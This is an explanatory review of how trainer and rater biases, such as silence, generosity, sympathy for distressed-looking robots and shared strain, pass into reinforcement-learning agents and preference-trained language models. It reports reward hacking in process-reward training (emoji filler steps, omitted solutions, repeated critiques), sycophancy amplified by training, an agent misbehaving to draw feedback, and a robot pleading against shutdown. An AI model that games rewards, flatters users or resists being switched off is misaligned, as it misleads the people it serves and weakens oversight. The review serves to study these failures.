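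A learner that records silence as a score of 0 is worse off. Suppose steady praise has raised its predicted score for a good action to 1, and each new signal moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards that signal's value. After five silences, the prediction is down to 0.33. If early encouragement left an inferior action with a predicted score of 0.4, the learner switches to it. The trainer sees the lapse, corrects it and falls silent again, and the lapse can recur.

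Feedback that becomes more frequent over time distorts the scores in a different way. If a trainer rewards half of the good moves at first and nearly all of them later, an early good move averages 0.5 and an equally good late one averages nearly 1. The learner will come to prefer whatever it was doing when the trainer became more attentive. Thomaz and colleagues add that ordinary reinforcement learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, so these players gave more feedback as it became less useful.

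Knox and colleagues tested whether an agent could keep its trainer involved by misbehaving. Their Tetris agent chose worse moves when its trainer's recent feedback dropped off. They compared it with an agent that always made the move it rated highest, and with one that misbehaved just as much but on a schedule copied from another trainer's session. Across all the trainers, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly, and neither misbehaving agent learned to play as well as the one that always made its highest-rated move.

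The idea had more support among people who had trained their agents reasonably well, since a deliberate mistake stands out only if the agent usually plays well. Among them, the 10 trainers whose agents reacted to their silence gave more feedback than the 16 with well-behaved agents, but the difference was only marginally significant. Selecting trainers by their results also weakens the protection of random assignment.

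Knox and colleagues offer two reasons why the misbehaving agents did not learn more. The trainers may have become frustrated and given worse feedback, or the extra feedback may have been about the wrong moves. An agent that plays badly on purpose learns which of its bad moves is worst, but it needs to learn how to choose among its good ones. Misbehaving on purpose would also not correct a learner that scores silence as 0 if the trainer punishes the deliberate mistakes but still gives no feedback on the good moves, because the predictions for those moves would keep falling.

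## Sympathy for a learner that looks hurt or sad

*Empathic Humans Punishing an Emotional Virtual Agent* (Wächter, Kuhnert and Ragni, 2017) comes closest to testing whether trainers hold back criticism because a learner looks hurt.

### A face that shows pain

Twenty-four students each helped a male character on a computer screen with a memory test. The student read out a row of four to ten digits, the character repeated it, and the student then pressed one of six keys. The experimenter explained that three keys charged the character's battery and the other three gave it electric shocks of different strengths. Students could respond to a mistake however they liked.

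The character's answers were scripted, and it got 10 of the 21 rows wrong, with errors more frequent as the rows got longer. For half the students, its face showed pain after a shock and happiness after a reward. For the other half, its expression stayed neutral, though it still blinked and appeared to breathe.

Wächter and colleagues scored each response from 1 for the strongest reward to 6 for the strongest shock and added up the scores, so a higher total means harsher feedback. Students who saw the expressive face averaged 53.5, and the others averaged 57.25. Sympathy would lower the total, as happened here, but the difference is less than a fifth of a step per answer and far from significant (p = .51). The expressive face did not make students significantly slower to punish either.

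With only 12 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The totals had a standard deviation of about 10, so the 3.75-point gap has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points either way. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take around 100 students per group.

The control group was also a poor comparison, because both versions of the character said "Au" after a shock and "Mmmmh" after a reward. The experiment therefore compared a learner that sounded hurt with one that also looked hurt, and some students hardly looked at the screen. If the cry had already made them sympathetic, the face could add little. Wächter and colleagues conclude that the agent's emotional expression is not what makes people compassionate, but showing that would require a character that stays silent when shocked.

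Differences between the students mattered more. Those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire gave kinder feedback (r = −.44, negative because high totals mean harsh feedback). They also found it harder to punish the character (r = .59) and felt less fair and less safe while doing so. Empathy accounts for about a fifth of the variation in harshness, though in a sample of 24 the true figure could be close to zero or much larger. The correlation also doesn't prove that pity for this character caused the kindness, since empathic people may believe encouragement works better.

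The totals also show that the students punished mistakes mildly. The average total across both groups was 55.4. If a student gave all 11 right answers the strongest reward, the punishments for the 10 wrong answers would have to average 4.4, which is between the mildest shock and the middle one. If the rewards were weaker, the punishments would have to be milder still.

Gentle punishment does little harm to a myopic learner but can do more to a far-sighted one. If the robot's pained face led the trainer in the corridor to reduce her average punishment for a backward step from 0.97 to 0.5, each lap would earn a net +0.5 and the robot would go back to pacing.

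### Cute robots

Eggers and colleagues tested whether a cute learner gets more praise. Fourteen people pressed "p" or "n" while watching recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. A tablet on the robot displayed its eyes. In the cute version, they were large and halfway down the face, roughly like a baby's. In the other version, they were smaller and higher up. Each person judged four runs by each version, two successful and two failed.

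People rated the first face cuter, at 4.0 out of 5 against 2.8. They gave the cute robot 2.65 positive presses for every negative one and the other robot 1.71, or about 73 and 63 per cent positive feedback. The difference was not significant (p = .061), even on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .12. Eggers and colleagues acknowledge the lack of significance when they report the result, but they still conclude that cuteness has a statistical impact on feedback.

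A few people with extreme ratios could have produced the whole difference. Someone who presses "p" ten times and "n" once has a ratio of 10, and the standard deviation for the cute robot was 2.26. The robot's gripper also broke partway through the study, though the people who saw it broken showed a similar pattern.

The study gives clearer evidence of a general positive bias. Half the runs were failures by design, so improvement can't explain why both robots got more praise than criticism. Many participants encouraged both robots, and one said the robot "is trying his best". Participants knew their presses would not change what the robot did, so they can't have been praising it to get a better performance. However, a failed run can include good moves, so part of this praise may have been deserved.

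*The carrot and the stick* (Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter, 2008) found that people treated a robot dog called AIBO similarly. In the main experiment, 25 students named or counted objects in pictures, once with AIBO as their partner and once with another person. They could give their partner points for right answers and take points away for wrong ones. They praised AIBO significantly more often than the human partner (p = .014) but punished the two equally.

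The students didn't notice they were doing this. When asked afterwards how often they had praised each partner, they underestimated their praise for AIBO by more than their praise for the human. A designer therefore can't rely on trainers' own estimates to correct for their generosity.

The extra praise may have had more to do with low expectations than with affection. The experimenters had told the students that the task was much harder for a robot, and the students were more satisfied with AIBO's performance than with the human's. Trainers in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment likewise praised a mediocre step if they had just watched the dog perform badly. Students in the AIBO study could praise only correct answers, so their praise never rewarded a mistake. Only five of the 25 students thought they were really playing with a robot.

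In a smaller, earlier study, 12 people played with partners that included AIBO, shown only as a photograph. Some said they found it very cute and did not want to punish it. They punished it less often than the human or the computer when it made few errors, but the overall differences between partners were not significant.

### Stochastic TAMER

Eggers and colleagues also propose a way to protect a learner from generous trainers. Their program, Stochastic TAMER, keeps a score for the trainer and lowers it when she praises an action that the task's own reward marks as poor. If the score drops below a set threshold, the program starts changing each of her positive presses to a negative one with probability p. If the score stays low, p gradually increases.

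The effect on the learner is easy to work out. If the trainer praises a move with probability q and criticises it otherwise, the learner's average signal for that move is

2q(1 − p) − 1

Suppose the trainer praises every good move and also 60 per cent of the bad ones. Without the correction, a good move averages +1 and a bad one +0.2, so a TAMER agent may get stuck repeating the bad move. With the correction at p = 0.3, the good move averages +0.4 and the bad one −0.16, so the agent switches from the bad move to another.

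However, the gap between the two moves has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.56, so the agent needs more feedback to tell them apart. If p rises above 0.5, even a move the trainer always praises has a negative average.

Eggers and colleagues tried the program on a small grid with pits, a monster and a treasure. When half the feedback was positive, it scored higher than ordinary TAMER and earned a positive total by the sixth attempt. When two-thirds was positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18. The new program did better but had not reached 0 after ten attempts. With ideal feedback, the two programs performed identically because the correction never switched on. The tests were brief and did not use the feedback people had given the cute robot.

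A more basic objection is that the program needs the true reward for each action to evaluate the trainer. People train robots by hand largely because nobody has written down that reward. If a designer has it, the robot can learn from it directly. Even a designer who wanted to keep the trainer could use it to correct only the wrong presses, instead of flipping good and bad ones alike.

The idea might still work as calibration. A trainer could first teach a practice task with a known reward, and the program could measure how generous she is and apply that estimate to the real task. But if she is kinder to some robots than to others, the practice robot would have to look and behave like the one in the real task.

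### Reluctance to harm or switch off a machine

Many more experiments have tested whether people mind mistreating a machine. Most measured something other than training feedback, such as how long people hesitated or how guilty they felt.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues measured people's hesitation to switch off a robot. People spent eight minutes playing a code-breaking game with the iCat, a cat-faced robot that offered them suggestions. The experimenter then told them to switch it off, which they believed would permanently erase its memory and personality. The robot pleaded to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

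People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off an iCat robot that had been clever and agreeable, compared with 11.8 seconds for one that had been neither. But these groups had only 8 and 11 people, and all 38 participants whose data the researchers used eventually switched the robot off. Every version of the robot pleaded, so the experiment can't show how much the pleading mattered.

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal also measured hesitation, in a 2015 experiment that Wächter and colleagues summarise. They asked people to smash a Hexbug Nano, a tiny robotic toy, with a mallet. More empathic people waited longer before striking, but whether the toy was moving made no significant difference. As in the memory test, the person's empathy predicted the response better than the machine's behaviour did. Neither experiment shows whether hesitant people would give different feedback, since a trainer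 can hesitate before pressing "bad" and still press it.

A plea can change what people do when they have a free choice. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, 85 people talked to Nao, a small humanoid robot, for about ten minutes. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them that they could switch it off if they liked. Nao protested to 43 of them, saying it was scared of not waking up again. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no protest.

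Some of those who left Nao on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, worried about making a mistake, or surprised. Those who switched it off took about twice as long when it protested, 10 seconds rather than 4.7. The delay was longest, at 14 seconds, when Nao had been businesslike beforehand, compared with 6 seconds when it had been friendly and had talked about itself. If sympathy for a likeable companion were the main cause, people should have hesitated longer with the friendly Nao, so much of the delay may have been surprise at hearing a businesslike robot say it was afraid.

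Versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are closer to training, because participants have to punish a learner for mistakes. In the 1960s, Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for errors in a word test. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) replaced the actor with a virtual woman.

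Six of the 23 people who could see and hear the learner throughout withdrew before giving all the shocks, according to the review *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*. All 11 who communicated with her only by text continued to the end. If seeing and hearing her made no difference, a split this lopsided would still occur about one time in 13. Wächter and colleagues suggest that seeing the learner's body may have made the difference, whether or not it showed pain.

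In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) had participants give electric shocks to a physical robot with a face, moving arms and a synthetic voice. As the voltage rose, the robot shook harder and said the shocks were hurting and it wanted to stop. All 20 participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent in the version of Milgram's experiment that the study copied. The experimenter urged participants on whenever they wanted to stop, but they also showed compassion for the robot, so people can evidently punish a learner they feel sorry for.

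These experiments measured actual punishments, but the rules fixed the strength of each shock, so participants could decide only whether to continue. A trainer at home has no experimenter beside her and may behave more like the people who left Nao on. When people can choose the strength, the robot's physical presence may also affect how severely they punish it. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, cite an experiment in which people punished a robot in the room less severely than a virtual copy of it. But the AIBO study found no such effect when the dog sat behind the student.

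Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University asked people to shake a robot violently and measured how guilty they felt. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that they felt guiltier when the robot made pitiful sounds or widened its eyes to look sad. She also let people choose between shaking the robot and doing a boring task. Most were happy to shake a silent robot but chose the boring task when the robot cried.

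That choice shows that people will give up a few minutes to avoid making a robot cry. A trainer can avoid it without giving up anything, by not pressing the key, so she may need less sympathy to hold back. But criticism helps a robot learn, while shaking it serves no purpose, and a trainer who keeps this in mind may be less reluctant to criticise.

People also try to help software. Brogan's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes an experiment in which 244 people played an on-screen ball-tossing game with another human player and an AI agent. When the other player left the agent out, most participants tended to throw it the ball more often. The agent wasn't learning and the throws weren't a judgement of its play, but participants favoured it without any appeal or sad face to prompt them.

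### Chatbots that apologise with feeling

Language models can express distress in words, without a face or a voice. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, tested how people respond when a chatbot does this after failing at a task. Each of 244 people labelled 20 pictures together with a chatbot. The chatbot labelled the first 12 correctly and the last eight incorrectly. It then apologised and said it had been working long hours in dusty conditions with poor cooling.

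The apology was emotional for half the participants, with expressions of sadness, self-blame and helplessness, and purely factual for the rest. Li and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot had a human name and silhouette and whether it used emojis. Most of the chatbot's lines were scripted, but GPT-4 wrote the greeting and short replies that linked the script to what the participant had written.

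Participants felt more sympathy for the emotional chatbot than for the factual one (4.8 versus 3.3 on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to help it (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5). The researchers also scored the emotional support in each participant's messages from 1 to 9. Converted from the reported logarithms, the typical scores were about 3.0 for the emotional chatbot and 2.2 for the factual one, both in the band the researchers define as no support. The typical score reached 4.4, in the band for limited support, only when the chatbot combined emotional language, emojis and a human identity.

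The emotional apology changed participants' feelings, messages and stated intentions, but they were not asked to grade the chatbot's work. The question about willingness to help gave "correcting a wrong label" as an example. If sympathy makes people more willing to correct mistakes, it could improve the feedback a model receives. But a sympathetic person might equally correct the label and then give the chatbot a good rating to cheer it up. Testing this would require an experiment that collected both corrections and ratings.

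Commercial models sometimes produce such language without a script. In August 2025, users shared screenshots of Google's Gemini calling itself a disgrace after it failed to fix some code. A Google manager blamed a looping bug. The same month, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly because Claude Opus 4 had shown what the company called apparent distress in tests. Neither case shows whether people judged the models' answers more kindly as a result. Testing that would require an experiment in which raters score identical answers with and without an expression of distress.

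A learner's emotional displays can also help its teacher. In *Robots that express emotion elicit better human teaching* (Leyzberg, Avrunin and colleagues, 2011), people taught a robot better when it expressed emotion. They demonstrated dances to the robot, which appeared to copy them. After each attempt, the robot received an accuracy score and the person decided whether to demonstrate the dance again.

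The difference may lie in what triggers the display of emotion. When a robot looks disappointed after a low score, it draws attention to a dance that needs more practice. A wince after every shock, however, conveys nothing about the character's answers and makes the next shock harder to give. Removing all emotion from a learner could therefore remove useful information along with the sympathy.

### Whether sympathy is a mistake

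Calling this reluctance a bias assumes that punishment can't hurt the learner. If the shocks in the memory test had been real, a student who refused to give one would have recognised the wrong answer but decided that correcting it wasn't worth the pain. The error would be in a program that counted her restraint as approval, not in her judgement of the answer.

Stochastic TAMER would be even worse in that case, because it would turn some of the praise from a trainer who did not want to punish into punishment.

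People had no good reason to think that any of the machines in these experiments could suffer. The machines' cries and pleas came from scripts or simple rules, and a designer could have added the same lines to any household appliance. A negative reward is not evidence of pain either. A myopic learner that receives +1 for good moves and 0 for bad ones will behave identically to one that receives 0 and −1, provided the second learner's starting predictions are also 1 lower. Only the second ever receives a "punishment", so whether a learner can be harmed must depend on something other than the sign of its rewards.

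There may be reasons not to mistreat a machine that feels nothing. Bartneck and Keijsers mention the argument that cruelty to robots could encourage cruelty to people, and the view that some acts are wrong even if nobody suffers. Their experiment suggests many people share this intuition. They showed 127 people clips of the same abuse directed at either a human or a realistic computer-generated robot, and found no significant difference in how acceptable viewers considered it.

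But these arguments concern abuse, and telling a robot that it made a bad move isn't abuse. They are much stronger arguments against describing the negative key as an electric shock, as in the memory test, than against having a negative key.

People's emotional reactions are also a poor guide to whether a machine can be harmed. Philosophers call a being whose interests matter morally a *moral patient*, and one that can be responsible for what it does a *moral agent*. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) tested how a robot's displays of emotion affected people's willingness to hold it responsible for a wrong it had admitted. Two online studies found that people may punish a robot because it seems to lack feelings. In a third study, participants met the robot in person and were not willing to blame or punish it.

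This was punishment for a moral wrong, which has a different purpose from training feedback. Still, if people are harsher to machines that seem unfeeling, they would be harshest to a learner that could suffer but couldn't show it.

To address this mismatch, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed an "emotional alignment design policy" in 2025, which says that designers should build AI systems that provoke emotional reactions appropriate to the systems' capacities and moral status. A design can provoke too much concern, as when a program that feels nothing has a crying face, or too little, as when a system that could suffer has a blank interface. It can also provoke the wrong kind of reaction.

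For a simple learner such as a TAMER agent, the policy and good engineering both call for leaving out the pained face. The ball-tossing study similarly recommends that developers avoid making agents overly human-like, so that people can tell virtual interaction from the real thing. Commercial incentives may push the other way. In Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot*, Wieringa warns that companies could exploit people's compassion once they find a way to make money from it.

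The policy is harder to apply when nobody knows whether a system has morally relevant experiences, and some people argue this is true of advanced language models. Experts disagree about what would count as evidence, and a model's own words are weak evidence because training shapes them. For example, if raters give sad answers higher scores, training could make a model sound sadder regardless of its inner state. A developer who trains the sadness out may be correcting a false impression, but may also be hiding real sadness.

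A trainer can give accurate feedback without knowing whether the learner can suffer. Suppose she has one key that marks an answer wrong without causing a visible reaction, and another that comforts or encourages the learner without changing its estimate of the answer. She has no reason to soften her judgement if the learner can't suffer, and if it can, she can still tell it about the mistake in the mildest way available. Thomaz and Breazeal's motivation button for Sophie's trainers worked on the same principle.

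## How a rater's leaning passes into a preference-trained model

Asking raters to compare finished answers removes some of the distortions of live training and leaves others untouched.

### Which habits survive a comparison

If a rater is equally generous to both answers, the generosity cancels out, because only the gap between their scores matters. Rising standards also cancel out, because a rater who expects more of this month's model than of last month's holds both of the new model's answers to the higher standard. Pity can cancel out too. If a chatbot has grovelled earlier in a conversation, a rater choosing between two possible next replies feels equally sorry for it when she judges each one.

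Kindness towards only one of the answers does not cancel out when the rater compares them. Suppose A is better than B by 2 points, so a neutral rater picks A 88 per cent of the time. If B comes with a miserable apology and the rater's sympathy adds 1.5 points to it, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and she picks A only 62 per cent of the time. With 2.5 points of sympathy, the gap becomes −0.5 and she picks B, the worse answer, 62 per cent of the time.

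The reward model is trained only on her choices, so in the first case it learns a gap of 0.5. It still ranks the two answers correctly, but the language model has a quarter of the incentive to write the better one, and another trait that raters like can then outweigh that incentive.

A rater's attempt to guide the model can also affect what it learns. She may pick the weaker answer because it finally shows its working and she wants to encourage that. Reward model training uses her vote as a judgement of the whole answer.

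### Loops when every step earns a reward

As Knox and colleagues describe, a chatbot trained on single responses is rewarded only at the end of each response, so it has no positive circuit to exploit, meaning that it can't collect the same reward twice by repeating a pleasing sentence.

Longer tasks weaken this protection. A model that writes software or searches the web may take dozens of actions before anyone can judge the result. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the longer the task, the harder it is to tell from a single final reward which actions helped, and lists several methods that add a signal for individual steps. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that frequent rewards for single turns speed up training, though they need tuning to the algorithm. But a model that adds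 up its rewards step by step can again collect more by prolonging the task than by finishing it, like the agent that paces the corridor instead of reaching the doorway.

Researchers have seen this happen in mathematics. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model with a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution for correctness. In one solution, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The model then kept adding steps that contained only a single word or an emoji. These scored as little as 0.12, but each still added to the total, which reached 146. The model ended up less accurate than one rewarded only for correct final answers.

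A program had labelled the steps used to train that scorer, so human generosity played no part. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained their scorer on steps that people had marked right or wrong, and rewarding the language model with the sum of the scores failed even faster. Within 25 updates the model was learning to write the opening "thinking" steps, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where mistakes could lose it points. After 80 updates its average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 per cent to about 30. Cheng and colleagues did not examine whether the markers had been lenient. Leniency would make the problem worse, because each undeserved good mark adds to the reward for writing more steps.

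The remedies all limit the reward a model can get from extra steps. Gao and colleagues tried subtracting a threshold from every score and capping the result at zero, so that extra steps could not add to the total. Knox and Stone had rejected all-negative rewards because their robots would have hurried towards any ending, good or bad, but in mathematics a separate reward for the correct answer distinguishes good endings from bad ones. Gao and colleagues also tried rewarding the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The middle terms cancel when these differences are added up, so length alone can't increase a solution's total reward. Both changes made training more stable.

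Cheng and colleagues instead valued each solution by its worst step. This delayed the trouble until about update 270, when the model began giving empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", which the scorer rated highly. Training stayed stable when a tenth of the problems also came with an answer that a program could check.

When a reward depends on how steps are counted, a model can exploit it by writing too many steps or too few. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many trivial steps when the reward depended on the share of correct steps. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, the models put the whole solution into one step. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques of answers learned to repeat the same critique. Its reward for the critiques went up while its reward for reaching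 the right verdict went down.

### How training amplifies a trait

Shapira and colleagues work out how, without loops, a rater's leaning reaches the model through the size of the reward gap and the strength of the training. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief the user has expressed, but their main theorem holds for any trait of an answer.

They start from the objective that balances reward against drift from the starting model. If the model could take on any policy at all, the best one would be

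π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its original probability, π₀, multiplied by a weight that grows with its reward and divided by Z. Dividing by Z, the average weight, makes the probabilities add up to 1. On this account, training only makes some of the answers the model could already give more common and others rarer.

Now let g be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for an answer without it, so that the average of g is the share of answers with the trait. Then

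share after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance under the starting model, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to have higher weights. If p is the share before training, the right-hand side becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of answers with the trait and m₀ the average weight of the rest. The trait spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always or almost never shows the trait, so a model that is sure of its facts has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

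When β is small, the weight e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the trait spreads if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the *mean reward gap*.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

To find the source of the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, carry no direct information about the gap. For each mixed pair, they convert the probability P that a rater prefers the agreeing answer into log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). The average over all mixed pairs is their measure of labeller bias. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and there are enough choices, this average equals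 the mean reward gap.

Suppose raters mildly prefer agreeable answers, favouring them 60 to 40 in every mixed pair. The log-odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, so the reward model scores agreeable answers about 0.41 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(β × ln 1.5), which is 1.5^β. If 30 per cent of the starting model's answers are agreeable, the odds are 3 to 7. At β = 5, training multiplies these odds by 7.6, which raises the share of agreeable answers to 76.5 per cent.

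| Optimisation pressure β | Share if 30% of answers start agreeable | Share if 1% start agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 37% |

A rare trait hardly moves at first, but enough pressure can still make it common.

The agreeable answers' overall win rate is not enough to predict the mean reward gap, because the gap averages the log-odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten agreeable answers win 60 per cent of their comparisons, while the tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 1 per cent. Agreeable answers still win 54 per cent overall. But the dangerous answers have log-odds of −4.6, which pulls the average down to −0.09, so corrective answers have the higher mean reward.

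But the mean gap predicts the outcome only under weak pressure. Under stronger pressure, the weights of the best-scoring answers dominate. In this example, training reduces agreement only while β is below about 0.1. At β = 5, the dangerous answers have almost disappeared, the mildly agreeable ones have become more common, and the agreeable share has risen from 30 to 75 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen, and that they can also go the other way when a few corrections score extremely well.

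Real choices may also fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues show that a positive labeller bias still guarantees a positive gap if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, a bias of 0.41 guarantees a gap only when the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. With a larger error, the gap may still exist, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

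Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters would favour agreement. A rater may choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder to the user, even if she doesn't share the user's belief. Or she may share the belief and so think the agreeing answer is correct. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They conjecture that having other people rate the answers would produce less sycophantic models, but they have not tested this.

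### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training. In *best-of-N* selection, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Here

share after selection − share before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is an answer's rank, expressed as the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher. The formula resembles the one for training, but only the order of the scores matters. Suppose that agreeable answers score slightly higher than corrections and that nothing else affects the scores. The selected answer is then agreeable unless all N answers are corrections. If 30 per cent start out agreeable, choosing the best of four gives an agreeable answer 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 per cent of the time, whether the gap is 0.41 or 0.01. With real answers, whose scores differ for many other reasons, a tiny gap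 would matter much less.

### Tests with open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are in three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from SycophancyEval, a set of factual questions to which a user adds a doubtful guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and suggests that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first.

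The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, which is too often to dismiss as accidental. The share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. Over the whole set of prompts, a version of that language model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the original. This can happen even if the gap favours correction on most prompts, because the remaining prompts can raise the overall rate if their gaps are larger or the starting model has lower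 confidence in the answers.

The best-of-N result is good evidence for the theory's second step, from reward to behaviour, although a match was likely because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The first step, from raters to reward, has less support. Shapira and colleagues did not calculate the labeller bias from real raters' choices and check it against the gap. The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, and the researchers acknowledge that a reward model might have been responding to an encouraging tone rather than to agreement itself.

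### Could training reinforce displays of distress?

The theorem also applies if g marks answers that express distress. People feel sorrier for a chatbot that apologises with feeling than for one that apologises factually. If that sympathy also makes raters choose distressed answers more often than their quality deserves, the reward model will learn to reward distress, and training will produce more of it. This is an inference from the mathematics and from experiments on sympathy, and no experiment seems to have tested the whole chain.

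Suppose sympathy adds 0.2 points to a distressed answer's score, enough for a rater to pick it over an otherwise identical answer 55 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of the starting model's answers express distress, training raises that share to about 5 per cent at β = 5 and 13 per cent at β = 10. The effect of one round is modest, but a later round that started from the new model would begin with a higher share.

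The inference could fail at the first step, because raters may find a grovelling answer irritating or unprofessional. The gap would then be negative, and training would remove the display. Both reactions may occur, with sympathy stronger for a brief apology and irritation stronger for a long one. Researchers could test this with the labeller-bias measure by showing raters pairs of answers that differ only in whether they express distress and averaging the log-odds of the raters' choices. They could then check whether a reward model trained on those choices has the same gap.

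Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave language models unsolvable puzzles and ordinary questions, and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model graded each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. After eight turns, more than 70 per cent of conversations with Google's Gemma 27B had scored 5 or more, the level of replies such as "Why is my brain struggling?". For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1 per cent.

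Soligo and colleagues then compared three models with their base versions, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as assistants. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed distress at broadly similar rates. Assistant training increased the rate in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the researchers had the models continue a reply that opened calmly, the trained Gemma expressed high frustration in 6 per cent of cases, its base version in 2 per cent, and the trained Qwen and OLMo in none.

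So this stage of training can strengthen a display of distress or nearly eliminate it. But the stage includes both imitating example answers and learning from preferences, and Soligo and colleagues did not trace Gemma's distress to either. Possible causes include sympathetic raters and example answers full of apologies.

A small number of comparisons can change how much frustration a model expresses. In one experiment, researchers paired 280 frustrated replies with calm replies to the same puzzles and trained Gemma to prefer the calm ones. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent across their tests. The same number of pairs favouring distress might have a comparable effect in the other direction, but sympathetic raters would favour distress only some of the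 time, whereas every pair in this experiment favoured calm.

Training can also change the emotion a model displays without using preference comparisons. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 of its own correct, calmly narrated solutions and 1,500 episodes in which it found and fixed a planted error. Its frustration then rose less when a user rejected its answers. Two other interventions calmed the model just as much but made it worse at correcting errors, so a developer who selects only for composure may lose that more useful ability.

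### Strain that raters share

Raters' feelings can affect their choices even when the model shows no feelings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They reason that distressed people look for closeness and reassurance, and that people judge things partly by how they feel at the time. A strained rater might therefore mark down an answer that moves quickly from sympathy to practical advice.

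It seems natural to expect that thousands of raters would average out one another's moods. They would if some moods pushed towards comfort and others away from it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show why a shift that strained raters share survives. Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers the comforting answer, f the fraction of comparisons made under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the probability. The average over all comparisons is

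(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

The number of raters doesn't appear in this formula. More comparisons bring the measured average closer to p₀ + fδ, never back to p₀.

In one illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a fifth of comparisons come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even choice between two answers then becomes 53 to 47, which gives the comforting answer a reward advantage of 0.12. At β = 5, that advantage multiplies the answer's odds by about 1.8, which would raise a trait from 30 per cent of answers to 44 per cent. They chose these inputs to show the mechanism, and nobody has measured the real values.

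Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to detect. Raters with the same employer, schedule and material tend to make similar errors, so each extra rater adds less information. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. With 1,000 independent choices, the standard error of the measured average would be about 1.6 percentage points, and a 3-point shift would start to be detectable. With 48, the standard error is about 7 points, and the same shift can't be distinguished from noise. Checking whether raters agree with one another doesn't help, because the strained raters do agree, and neither does testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the same group of raters, because these contain the same shift.

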